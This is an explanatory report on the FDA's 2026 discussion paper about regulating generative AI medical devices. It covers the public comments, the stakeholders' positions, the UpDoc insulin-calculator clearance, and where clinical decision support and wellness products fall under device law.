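# The 2026 public comments on how the FDA should regulate generative AI medical devices

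## What did the FDA ask, and why does generative AI make device review hard?

On 18 August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines and medical devices, published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. This discussion paper is about devices that use the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In it, the agency's device centre describes ideas it is considering and asks the public 26 questions. Anyone could answer some or all of them until 19 October by filing a comment in docket FDA-2026-N-7874, a public file on Regulations.gov. By early November people and organisations had submitted more than 500 comments.

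Many of the commenters' disagreements come from a few rules of device law that Congress and the FDA wrote with more predictable products in mind.

### When software is a medical device

US law defines a medical device mainly by its purpose. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA briefing for its outside advisers, explains the rules and how generative AI fits them. An instrument, machine, implant or similar article is a device if, among other criteria, its maker intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Software can meet that definition, but Congress has excluded some kinds, including programs for hospital administration and programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease. The FDA also does not enforce its requirements for some low-risk products that may well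 be devices, such as simple health reminders for patients with chronic illness. It calls this policy enforcement discretion. The agency concentrates on software that could endanger a patient if it failed, such as a program that analyses one person's data and recommends a treatment.

The central legal concept is intended use, the general purpose that the people responsible for a product's labelling objectively intend for it. The FDA infers that purpose from the company's claims about the product, the product's design and how the company distributes it, so a disclaimer on the label does not necessarily determine the intended use. The same language model can fall outside device law when a clinic uses it to request insurance approvals and inside it when a company sells it to diagnose patients.

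The FDA assigns each medical device to one of three classes according to risk. Class I devices carry the lowest risk and can usually be sold without prior review, although their makers must still follow general rules such as registering the device and reporting injuries. Class II devices carry moderate risk, and the FDA can add special controls, such as a requirement to monitor performance after sale. Class III devices carry high risk.

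For devices that do need review there are three main routes to market:

- **510(k)** is for a device of low to moderate risk that resembles one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The manufacturer has to show that the two are "substantially equivalent".
- **De Novo** is for a device of low to moderate risk that has no predicate.
- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices.

The 510(k) route is the FDA's largest premarket programme. To use it, a new device must have the same intended use as an existing device, called its predicate, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. In the 2024 briefing, the agency thought a generative AI device would probably raise such questions even if it did the same job as a conventional predicate. Many generative AI products would then have to go through a longer review.

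### Generative AI and foundation models

Most AI in medical devices today does recognition or prediction, such as outlining an organ on a scan, sorting images into categories or estimating a patient's risk of sepsis. These models generally give the same result for the same input, even if nobody can fully explain how they reached it.

Generative AI learns patterns from text, images or sound and produces new material that resembles what it was trained on. A large language model, which works with text, does this by estimating which words are likely to come next. Its answer to a medical question is therefore text that is likely to follow the question, and it may or may not be true. A foundation model is a generative model general enough to serve many tasks. Its developer trains it on so much data that no one can know everything the data contain. Other companies then adapt it to their own products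 by training it further, writing standing instructions (prompts) for it, connecting it to documents it can look up, or adding filters that block certain answers.

Foundation models are not usually medical devices, because their developers do not generally intend them for a medical purpose. A product that a company builds on one can be a device. The FDA says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices," as the consultancy Innolitics reported in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The agency uses the term "generative AI-enabled device" for a product that meets the legal definition of a device and in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. People can disagree about what counts as "integral," as the case of UpDoc below shows.

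### Why ordinary review struggles

Reviewers can test a conventional program that looks for nodules on chest scans by running it once on each of a large set of scans on which radiologists have already marked the nodules, then counting what it misses and what it flags wrongly. This method requires that the inputs all be of one kind, so that a sample can represent them, and that each have a known right answer. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes passages of the discussion paper in which the FDA concedes that such testing may be impractical for generative AI because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large.

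The first difficulty in reviewing these devices is the range of possible inputs. A chatbot that suggests possible diagnoses may accept free text, laboratory values, vital signs and a patient's own account of what happened, in any order and any wording. Users will eventually enter a combination that nobody tried during development. The FDA wrote in 2024 that evaluating every conceivable input would be unreasonable.

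A single device may also perform many subtasks. In one conversation it might ask follow-up questions, interpret a blood test, explain a diagnosis and advise on what to do next, and a good score on one of these is weak evidence about the others. In imaging, the FDA gives the example of a model that learned to identify tumour tissue on biopsy images and could then work across several tissue types and imaging methods. A reviewer has to ask for evidence on each tissue type.

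Generative AI's outputs also vary. Some of the variation is deliberate, since developers can set how much randomness enters the choice of each word. Some comes from the size of the models, which have billions of adjustable values, so a slight change in the phrasing of a request can produce a different response. A reviewer therefore learns less from one correct test answer than they would with conventional software. The tester has to repeat the question, reword it, and decide how much variation among the answers is acceptable.

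Variation matters more because generative models' false statements, which engineers call hallucinations or confabulations, read as fluently as true ones. In November 2024, Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, a large radiology practice, told the FDA's advisers about a tool her practice used to draft the concluding summary of a radiology report from its body, MedTech Dive reported. A panel of radiologists examined 3,000 reports and found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the drafts, compared with 1% of the final versions that a radiologist had edited. In one case, the report described a femur without naming the leg, and the model labeled it the right femur when it was the left.

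These are one company's results for one tool, and models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the 4.8% is a poor guide to how a current system would perform. The difference between the two figures is more useful, because it shows that expert editing cut the error rate by about four fifths but still left some errors. Kottler worried that a radiologist cannot easily stay alert, exam after exam, for a mistake that appears one time in twenty. A patient reading the output at home would have no comparable training.

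Hallucination also causes a legal problem, because it blurs a device's intended use. The FDA's briefing describes a product meant to summarise a conversation between a doctor and a patient. If the summary includes a diagnosis that the doctor never raised, the product is diagnosing, which its maker never planned. The briefing's other example is an app that checks whether the medical literature reports an interaction between a herb and a drug entered by the user. A conventional version is low-risk and falls under enforcement discretion. A generative version with the same stated purpose might invent an interaction, or suggest a different combination of herb and drug as a treatment. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes a more gradual change, in which a conversation opens with general information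 and becomes more directive. A device's class, its route to market and the evidence it needs all depend on its intended use, so a product is hard to review when that use is hard to define. The FDA's advice in 2024 was to control the model better and to consider whether generative AI is the right tool for the job.

The last difficulty is that the manufacturer often does not control the model. A company that builds on someone else's foundation model may be unable to learn what data it was trained on or how it was trained, and the developer may change the model on its own schedule. FDA policy on ordinary off-the-shelf software already holds the device manufacturer responsible for safe performance, even though the manufacturer gives up control over the software's life cycle. That responsibility is harder to carry out with foundation models. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative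 AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) observes that when something goes wrong, it is difficult to attribute the error to the device itself. The manufacturer also makes changes to the prompts, the documents the model consults and the filters around it. An FDA decision rests on tests of the product at one moment, and changes by either company can make those tests out of date.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, saw less novelty here than the FDA did. She argued that the testing methods in the discussion paper amount to the verification and validation that device makers already carry out. She also thought the agency had skipped an earlier step. Before testing a device, a manufacturer has to write a specification of what it must do, which determines the pass marks. The FDA does not explain how to write one for a product whose outputs vary and which may keep changing after release. If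 Lenz is right, better tests alone will not remove the difficulty, because part of it lies in writing the specification.

### From the advisory committee to the discussion paper

The FDA took these problems to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, at the committee's first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024. The first day covered risk management and evaluation before sale, and the second covered monitoring after sale. According to the FDA's transcript of the second day, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), Troy Tazbaz, then head of the agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence, said the group had identified many problems and now needed to rank them. He asked whether the agency needed different evaluation frameworks or different guidance.

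Robert Califf, the FDA commissioner at the time, told the meeting he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical care, MedTech Dive reported. Michael Schlosser of the hospital chain HCA Healthcare said his organisation was not ready to let a generative model make the final decision on a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The committee agreed that it may be important for patients and clinicians to know when they are using a generative AI-enabled device, and recommended telling patients how the device contributed to their care.

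The committee returned to the subject in November 2025 to discuss digital devices for mental health. Much of the concern was about products the FDA does not regulate. MedTech Dive reported that William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the members that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, and that he cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users reported using one for their mental health.

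After two such meetings, many in the industry expected draft guidance, the document in which the FDA proposes how it will apply the law. The FDA instead published a discussion paper, which it says is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations about the evidence a manufacturer should submit. The paper also leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes. In its press release, the FDA presents the effort as part of the Trump administration's drive to use AI to bring medical products to market faster, and promises to safeguard patients.

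The paper runs to 30 pages and covers four areas:

- **Assessing risk.** The FDA outlines a grid that combines how independently a function acts with how much harm a wrong output could do.
- **Evaluation before sale.** The agency is considering tests of competence loosely modelled on the way doctors qualify.
- **Monitoring after sale.** Here the FDA asks, among other things, whether it could accept more uncertainty at the time of authorisation in return for closer monitoring later.
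- **Other topics.** These are chiefly a voluntary, confidential file in which the developer of a foundation model could describe it to the FDA, and "agentic" systems, which plan and carry out several steps on their own.

The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), noted that the FDA does not say which generative AI functions count as devices or explain how the new grid relates to Classes I, II and III.

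Formal rules could be a long way off. Covington recalled that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, with the main guidance documents only years later. By 2020, however, the agency had accepted the first predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer make agreed changes without a new submission, several years before Congress authorised them. Rick Abramson, who now heads the Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said that the agency again aims to issue formal guidance, some of it on generative AI in general and some on narrower topics, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. If the earlier pattern holds, decisions on individual products will set the first precedents.

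### What the FDA had authorised by late 2026

Public accounts conflict on whether any such precedent exists. In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI-enabled devices. MedTech Dive itself wrote that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Yet on 25 June the company UpDoc had announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models, as the law firm McGuireWoods reported in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, repeated the claim the same day in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). In August Innolitics cited clearance K253281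 as proof that a narrow function built on a language model can be cleared through the 510(k) route.

According to the FDA's database, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, the agency received UpDoc's submission, K253281, on 29 September 2025 and cleared it on 23 December as a drug dose calculator. The product helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician first sets the plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules.

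The summary accompanying the FDA's (2025) clearance letter compares UpDoc with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator. One main difference is that UpDoc's patients can enter data by voice or chat, through a component named the UpDoc Agent, while d-Nav's patients use a keypad. The company tested the software, its cybersecurity and how well people could operate it, but ran no clinical study. The FDA's own account of the review, *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, requires any later change under the agreed plan to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same data always lead to the same dose. Neither document contains the terms "generative AI" or "language model".

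The evidence that a language model is involved therefore comes from the company and press coverage. Innolitics, a consultancy, cited a January 2024 report that UpDoc was using several models, including GPT-4, but that was almost two years before the clearance and does not establish what the cleared version contains. Innolitics also admitted in June, despite the word "confirmed" in its headline, that it could not tell whether UpDoc's announcement referred to K253281 or to a newer clearance not yet in the public database.

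Both claims can probably be true. UpDoc says that a cleared product contains a language model. The department says that the FDA has authorised no generative AI-enabled devices, which the agency's 2024 definition limits to devices in which generative AI is integral. UpDoc's model does not decide whether to change a dose, as Digital Health Insights noted, so officials may regard the model as a way of entering data, though the department has not said that this is its reasoning.

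It is also not obvious that the reasoning would be right. Under the cleared design, the system must lock and send the patient to seek medical attention if the patient mentions a symptom that the clinician's plan does not cover. If a model handles the conversation and misses such a symptom, the calculator's arithmetic will be correct but based on incomplete information. Innolitics sees this as the greatest risk. It also suggests that the FDA probably accepted a 510(k) because the task is narrow and tightly bounded, even though the agency's view in 2024 was that generative technology would tend to rule one out. The evidence shows only that the FDA cleared an insulin calculator with a conversational front end.

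Two products now on their way to review would be a much harder test, because their generated text is itself the clinical content. In March 2026 the FDA granted "breakthrough" designation to Cognita Chest X-Ray, a model that interprets chest X-rays and drafts preliminary findings for a radiologist. In June the company Aidoc announced the same status for First Read, which drafts the text of chest X-ray reports. The programme is meant to support the development and review of devices that might diagnose or treat serious conditions more effectively. Designation does not mean that the FDA has cleared or approved a device for sale, according to the analysis on Mondaq.

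Patients can encounter generative AI that the FDA has not authorised. Through a pilot programme called TEMPO, the FDA exempts some digital health companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use, and one participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent, MedTech Dive reported. The glucose-sensor maker Dexcom added AI-generated wellness advice to an over-the-counter product in 2024 and said the feature needed no submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told the publication that companies were reluctant to go first and that most were keeping to areas such as administrative tools until the FDA clarified its requirements.

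## Who sent the 500 comments, and what does the number show?

The count of more than 500 comments comes from *GenAI*, a news report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), whose members guide medical products through review. The count dates from early November, about two weeks after the deadline. Agency staff often keep posting comments to Regulations.gov after a docket closes, so the final total may be higher.

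The FDA had asked to hear from device manufacturers, clinicians, consumers, researchers and the general public. Patients, healthcare providers and medical technology companies all replied, as Reuter reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The total of 500 doesn't show how many comments came from each group, which matters more than which groups replied. If patients wrote nine in ten, the FDA would learn mostly what people hope and fear from these products, whereas if companies did, it would learn mostly what testing costs and which tests are practical.

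### A larger response than in earlier rounds

The response is large for an FDA consultation on AI. About 130 stakeholders answered the agency's 2019 discussion paper on AI and machine learning, according to Medtech Insight's *A Brave New World*. More than 100 commented on its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in the development and regulation of drugs and other medical products, according to Citeline's *Guidance Feedback Highlights Outstanding Questions In AI Development*. Late in 2025 the agency asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use and received more than 100 comments, MedTech Dive reported.

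The 2026 total is therefore about four times the 2019 total. The comparison is rough, because some of these figures count commenters and others count comments, and the January 2025 draft was not only about devices. The cause of the increase is also unclear. Far more people have used a chatbot than in 2019, and the 2026 paper covers enough topics that almost anyone in healthcare could find a question to answer. An organised letter-writing campaign could also produce such an increase.

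Public dockets often include letter campaigns, in which a group writes a model letter and its supporters send it in under their own names. Each copy may count as a comment. Some agencies post only one example of a mass mailing, so the number of comments posted can be lower than the number received. Finding out how much this affects the 500 would require downloading the docket, grouping letters with nearly identical wording and sorting the rest by type of sender.

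The senders also chose themselves, so the comments are a poor guide to what the public, or even the industry, thinks on average. The 62-day deadline was easier to meet for a company with a regulatory department than for a patient who had never heard of a docket. The comments are more useful as a source of facts and arguments. Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the agency wanted to understand the challenges of these devices better and to inform future guidance. For those purposes, one hospital's record of a device's errors could be more useful than a hundred letters of general support.

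Commenters have asked the FDA for more clarity in every round. Medtech Insight reported that commenters in 2019 wanted more clarity and agreement on key terms, along with light regulation of software updates. Citeline found that commenters in 2025 asked for case studies, metrics and more concrete examples. In October 2026, the main US business lobby asked for objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine. Clarity is easy to ask for because the request commits the commenter to nothing, but companies have now been telling the FDA for seven years that they cannot tell what it wants.

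### The organisations and their interests

That business lobby is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which submitted *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) to the FDA on the last day of the comment period. The Chamber calls itself the world's largest business federation. Its members include device manufacturers, developers of foundation models, health systems and employers that pay for their workers' health coverage. Their interests differ. A manufacturer gains from getting to market quickly, while an employer paying for coverage has reason to want proof that a product works.

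The Chamber calls the FDA's risk grid "a meaningful conceptual advance" and wants the agency to use it when deciding how much evidence and what safeguards a device needs. It does not want the grid to determine a device's class or route to market, which it says existing law already governs. It also wants industry and standards bodies to help write the tests. It warns that rules that are too strict or too loose would delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment or let other countries take the lead in medical AI.

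The letter draws partly on a meeting the Chamber held in July 2026, a month before the discussion paper came out. More than fifty leaders from government, industry and healthcare attended, including FDA representatives. Some large organisations thus had a chance to talk to the agency before the docket opened. Individual patients rarely have that chance, and a comment may be their only way to reach the agency.

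The two largest trade associations for device makers are the Advanced Medical Technology Association (AdvaMed) and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association. Their members would pay for any new tests. The board that contributed to AdvaMed's AI roadmap includes representatives of the technology companies Microsoft, Google and Apple as well as the device makers Siemens and Philips, according to 24x7's *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation*. In an October 2025 submission to the White House science office, AdvaMed (2025) asked for changes to the way Medicare pays and for consistent rules across the FDA and the agencies responsible for Medicare and for health records.

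The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which represents a broader group of technology companies, made a similar commercial point in November 2025. It argued that hospitals struggle to adopt generative tools, and insurers struggle to cover them, because there is no standard way to prove that the tools are accurate. FDA guidance could help create a market for these companies' products.

Hospitals buy the devices, and they would do much of the work if the FDA required checks at each site. Robert Califf doubts that any US health system could do such checks. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) wrote to the FDA about these checks in the comment round on everyday performance.

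Doctors rely on some of these devices and could lose work to others. Both are true of radiologists, whose reports are among the first texts that companies want generative AI to draft. Their professional body, the American College of Radiology (ACR), told its members about the discussion paper and asked for their input while it prepared a reply. The American Medical Association (AMA), which speaks for doctors in all specialties, had a press release on FDA oversight of generative AI online by 7 August 2026, eleven days before the FDA published the paper. The release therefore gives the AMA's general position and is not a reply to the paper.

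| Organisation | Speaks for | Overall stance | When it took that stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Businesses of all sizes and sectors | Refine the risk grid, and leave device classes and routes to market to existing law | October 2026, in this docket |
| AdvaMed | Device manufacturers | The FDA's existing powers are probably enough | January 2025 |
| CTA | More than 1,200 technology companies | The FDA should issue risk-based guidance specific to generative AI | November 2025 |
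| ACR | More than 40,000 radiologists and related professionals | The FDA must adapt its review to generative AI | January 2025 |
| AMA | Doctors | Oversight should follow risk, protect patients and support innovation | By August 2026, before the paper |
| AHA | Nearly 5,000 hospitals, health systems and other organisations | Monitoring should follow risk | December 2025 |

Of these positions, only the Chamber's is a response to the discussion paper. The others are older or more general, and an organisation may support a principle but object to the FDA's version of it.

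Nearly everyone in the table favours regulating devices according to risk. This agreement does little to resolve how the FDA should regulate them, because nobody argues for ignoring risk and the groups can still disagree about which devices are risky. For instance, the Chamber objects to treating a function as riskier merely because a patient uses it, whereas the ACR wanted the FDA's controls to depend partly on how qualified the users are.

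The docket's total can mislead because it counts a letter from an association with thousands of member hospitals the same as a note from one patient. Multiplying each letter by its membership would be just as misleading. The AHA wrote in 2025 on behalf of its member organisations and its "clinician partners", including more than 270,000 affiliated physicians and 2 million nurses and other caregivers, but most of those nurses have probably never seen the letter.

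Memberships also overlap. A radiologist at a large hospital may belong to the ACR and the AMA and also be one of the AHA's affiliated physicians. A technology company can advise AdvaMed, belong to the Chamber and send its own letter. The FDA can therefore hear from the same interest several times, and the additional letters may not add new arguments.

### The dispute of January 2025

The sharpest disagreement among these groups predates the discussion paper. After the FDA's advisory committee met in November 2024, several organisations sent the agency recommendations. Al-Faruque (2025) compared the letters from AdvaMed and the ACR in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*. AdvaMed's letter came from its medical imaging division, so the dispute was largely between companies that make imaging products and doctors who use them.

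AdvaMed argued that the FDA already had the powers and rules it needed. The agency regulates a product based on its intended use and its balance of benefit and risk, regardless of the technology. It reviews devices before sale and oversees them afterwards. AdvaMed thought existing rules covered variable output, because a manufacturer must show in its submission how it controls the variation. The uses of generative AI in imaging were still emerging, and AdvaMed thought it would be a mistake to add powers or rules before anyone had identified a gap in the existing ones.

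It opposed a single label format for all generative products, arguing that different devices need very different explanations. It also opposed independent quality assurance laboratories, arguing that they would repeat much of the FDA's work and might misjudge a product because they did not understand the setting in which clinicians use it.

The ACR thought the usual premarket evaluation needed significant adaptation. It pointed out that most medical AI products on the market do not count as medical devices, so the FDA does not oversee them. It wanted an evaluation process that would help determine which products the agency should regulate. It also asked for controls that vary with a device's clinical impact, its users' qualifications and their ability to catch a mistake before it affects care. After a device is sold, the ACR wanted it validated at individual sites and its performance compared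 between them.

The college also asked for draft guidance on foundation models, with tiers of oversight based on risk. It said the FDA should set minimum requirements for the diversity of training data, as well as standard test protocols and benchmarks for particular clinical tasks. It also wanted mandatory testing across diverse groups of patients. It accepted that some of these measures might need new powers from Congress.

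Both groups supported risk-based regulation and oversight throughout a product's life, but they disagreed about the burden of proof. AdvaMed expected those who wanted new rules to show first that the existing ones fail. The ACR believed that the technology's novelty was reason enough to change the review. AdvaMed also treated the manufacturer's submission as the central evidence, while the ACR doubted that one submission could establish how a device would perform in every hospital.

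The ACR has the better argument on this last point. A manufacturer can control how much its model's answers vary and still not know how the model will handle another hospital's patients, scanners and reporting style. Nina Kottler's radiology practice learned how often its AI drafts were wrong by checking its own reports. But this example does not refute AdvaMed's main point, that the FDA has the power to require such checks. AdvaMed could also cite UpDoc's clearance through the ordinary 510(k) route, though that clearance is a weak precedent for generative AI.

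Each group also proposed arrangements that would benefit it. Under AdvaMed's proposals, its members would avoid new costs. The ACR recommended that regulators use existing quality programmes, including its own registries, and offered the expertise of its Data Science Institute. These interests are a reason to look for support for each group's arguments from someone with less at stake, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

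### Who has moved since

AdvaMed held the same position at the end of 2025. In the comment round on everyday performance, it told the FDA that the existing quality regulations for manufacturers already provide "robust mechanisms" for checking designs and watching devices after sale, MedTech Dive reported. It warned that new requirements duplicating these regulations could harm patients as well as innovation. According to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association also objected to separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. They said the FDA had written it with complex systems in mind and neglected simpler ones. The ACR also sent comments in the round on everyday performance (ACR, 2025).

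The FDA's position has changed more visibly than either group's. In November 2024 its officials were asking whether they needed a different way to evaluate these devices, and by August 2026 they were describing one. Several of the ACR's requests have counterparts in the discussion paper. The college wanted oversight to reflect whether users can intervene, and one axis of the FDA's grid is how independently a function acts. The college also asked for benchmarks for clinical tasks and documentation of foundation models, and the paper discusses both. The ACR notes that the 2024 committee meeting, where leaders of its Data Science Institute spoke, informed the paper. This doesn't prove that the college's letter changed anyone's mind, since others at the meeting raised some of the same problems.

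The ACR asked the FDA for draft guidance and mandatory testing. So far, the agency has only asked questions and raised the idea of a voluntary file on foundation models.

On the business side, the Chamber's letter of October 2026 falls between the two positions of January 2025. The Chamber accepts a risk framework made for generative AI, which AdvaMed had thought premature, but it agrees with AdvaMed that the established classes and routes to market should still determine how devices are regulated. The Chamber is a separate organisation with a wider membership, so its letter is not evidence that AdvaMed has changed its view.

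## Which generative AI health products should count as medical devices?

The FDA's discussion paper applies only to medical devices, but it does not settle which generative AI health products are devices. The agency accepts that some or all of the many uses of generative AI in healthcare "may not be functions that are the focus of FDA's device regulatory oversight" but, as Covington pointed out, does not say which ones. The paper's definition doesn't help, because it starts from products that already meet the legal definition of a device, as an article in the National Law Review noted. Many of these products depend on a legal category called clinical decision support, which, according to Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), the FDA mentions only in a footnote. Companies therefore have to work out from older rules whether their products are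 devices.

### The present line

The rules apply to each function of a program, so one function can be a device while another is not. Administrative functions are the easiest to classify. The FDA does not typically regulate AI that schedules appointments or handles bills, as Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) explain in *FDA Oversight*, a brief for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank.

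Wellness software is harder to classify because it falls into two groups, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to disease, is not a device by law. Software that relates healthy habits to a chronic disease may be a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements if the risk is low. An example is an app that tracks sleep and exercise to help people live well with anxiety. This second group has less protection from regulation because the FDA could change its policy without Congress.

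The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document from January, lists features that exclude a product from its general wellness policy, including treatment guidance, claims of clinical accuracy and alerts that recommend a specific clinical action. To judge whether a product is low risk, the agency asks whether it is invasive, whether it is implanted and whether it involves an intervention or technology, such as a laser, that could harm people unless specific controls are in place. The FDA wrote these questions mostly with physical hazards in mind. A chatbot is neither invasive nor implanted, and the third question would cover one that gives dangerous advice only if read broadly.

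Clinical decision support is software that helps someone decide about a patient's care. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some of it from the definition of a device. A function has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a published guideline.
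3. It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. One glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it fails the first criterion. Software meets the third criterion if it lists treatment options, but normally fails if it gives a specific diagnosis or instruction. However, when only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for a function that recommends that option and meets the other criteria.

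Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. The FDA's allowance can cover software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble for a doctor to consider, but not software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The agency is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which it says grows when there is little time to think.

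This guidance replaced a 2022 version that some in the industry found too strict. Sandalow and colleagues write that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, had warned that it might deter developers from building advanced but low-risk AI into health records. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found some helpful clarifications in the new version but no fundamental move towards deregulation. The new version does not mention generative AI.

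### Documentation tools

A tool that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's note is probably not a device if it records only what the doctor and patient said. Sandalow and colleagues put such software outside FDA oversight, but say the agency could regulate it if it also suggests diagnoses or treatments. A tool that makes those suggestions must qualify for the decision support exclusion to avoid being classed as a device.

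The note-writing tool should meet the first criterion with little trouble because it turns speech into words. By contrast, the FDA's example of a device that processes sound is software that analyses a cough or recited sentences to diagnose bronchitis. A note-writing tool that also screened the patient's voice for signs of depression would probably fail this criterion.

Doctors usually end a note with an assessment of the problem and a plan, and this part is difficult to classify. If the doctor said both aloud, the tool is transcribing, but if the doctor said neither and the model adds likely text, it has made a suggestion that looks like a record. In 2024 the FDA treated an invented diagnosis of this kind as a diagnosis by the product. But the exclusion depends on what the maker intends, and makers don't intend errors. The January guidance has no rule for a function that goes beyond the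 exclusion by mistake, or for how often it may do so before the mistake counts as part of its purpose.

There is firmer support for not treating a program that summarises a patient's record for a doctor as a device. The FDA lists patient data reports and summaries as functions that meet the third criterion. One of its examples is software that gathers possible care instructions and medication needs to help a professional prepare discharge papers. The program can use a radiologist's written report of a scan, but it becomes a device if it analyses the scan itself.

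The problem is the fourth criterion. For this criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker describe the software's inputs, method, underlying data and validation results, and that the software point out missing information. A company that builds on another firm's foundation model may not know what data the model was trained on. The guidance gives the example of a tool that plans follow-up after mammograms. Doctors know that its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it still fails the criterion, partly because they cannot see which variables influenced a recommendation.

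On a strict reading, few products built on language models would pass. But the FDA also accepts other approaches if they let the professional review the basis for the recommendation, so a summary that links every sentence to its source in the record might qualify. These links help a doctor catch false statements but are much less useful for catching omissions, since the doctor would have to read the whole record to find what is missing and would then have little use for the summary.

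The guidance also covers a product much like the one Nina Kottler described to the FDA's advisers in 2024. Software that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, can fall under enforcement discretion if a professional reviews and finalises the summary. The FDA thus relies on the radiologist's judgement, although Kottler's figures showed that editing did not remove every error. The two chest X-ray products with breakthrough status, from Cognita and Aidoc, also draft report text, but they cannot use the exclusion because they work from the image.

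### Products for patients

An app sold to patients for adjusting insulin is clearly a device. The third criterion covers only recommendations to professionals, and the FDA says that decision support for patients or caregivers meets the device definition. Its examples include software that calculates a mealtime insulin dose from the patient's food, glucose and expected activity. That software also fails the fourth criterion, because the decision is urgent. The wellness policy doesn't cover such an app either, because it excludes products that provide outputs for treatment decisions such as medication dosing. UpDoc's decision to seek clearance for its insulin calculator fits these rules.

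An app that encourages sleep and a balanced diet to help people live well with type 2 diabetes could stay under the wellness policy. But if the app has a chat window, a user might ask whether to take less insulin after a run. The maker would have to train or instruct the model to decline such questions, or accept that the app contains a dosing function.

The hardest case is a general chatbot that someone asks about chest pain, because it is unclear whether the developer intends any medical purpose. The FDA would have little doubt that software sold for assessing chest pain is a device. Even when only doctors use it, the agency regards software that identifies possible heart attacks from ECG reports and blood tests as a device, because the output is specific and the decision is urgent.

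Lebanon 24's Arabic news report *تشات جي بي تي في مواجهة القضاء... اتهامات بتقديم نصائح طبية خطيرة* carries a statement that an OpenAI spokesperson gave to Newsweek. The spokesperson said that the company's terms exclude using ChatGPT for medical diagnosis or treatment, that people still use it for health information, and that the company takes seriously the need to make those answers as reliable and safe as possible. Lawyers on either side could quote this statement. The terms suggest that ChatGPT has no medical purpose, but the FDA also considers a product's design, and a company that works to improve its medical answers is to some degree designing for medical use. The company could reply that encyclopaedias are not considered devices, even though their publishers also try to get the medicine right.

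In a paper on digital mental health devices, the FDA wrote that foundation models "may not themselves be medical devices", yet it described "AI therapists" as a new kind of device. That settles the status of a product whose maker offers it as a therapist, but leaves open whether a general chatbot is a device when a user asks it to act as a therapist.

The wellness policy would give developers trying to stay within it a reason to make the answer to the chest-pain question vaguer and less safe. A good answer to someone with crushing chest pain is that it could be a heart attack and that they should call an ambulance. Under the policy, a product may tell users that an evaluation by a professional may be helpful, but it may not name a condition or recommend a specific clinical action.

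### The case for keeping the line

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wants the FDA to decide whether each function is a device, taking account of legal exclusions, before applying its risk grid. It also asks the agency to say that using generative AI, being used in a clinical setting, or having safeguards should not by itself determine whether a function is a device.

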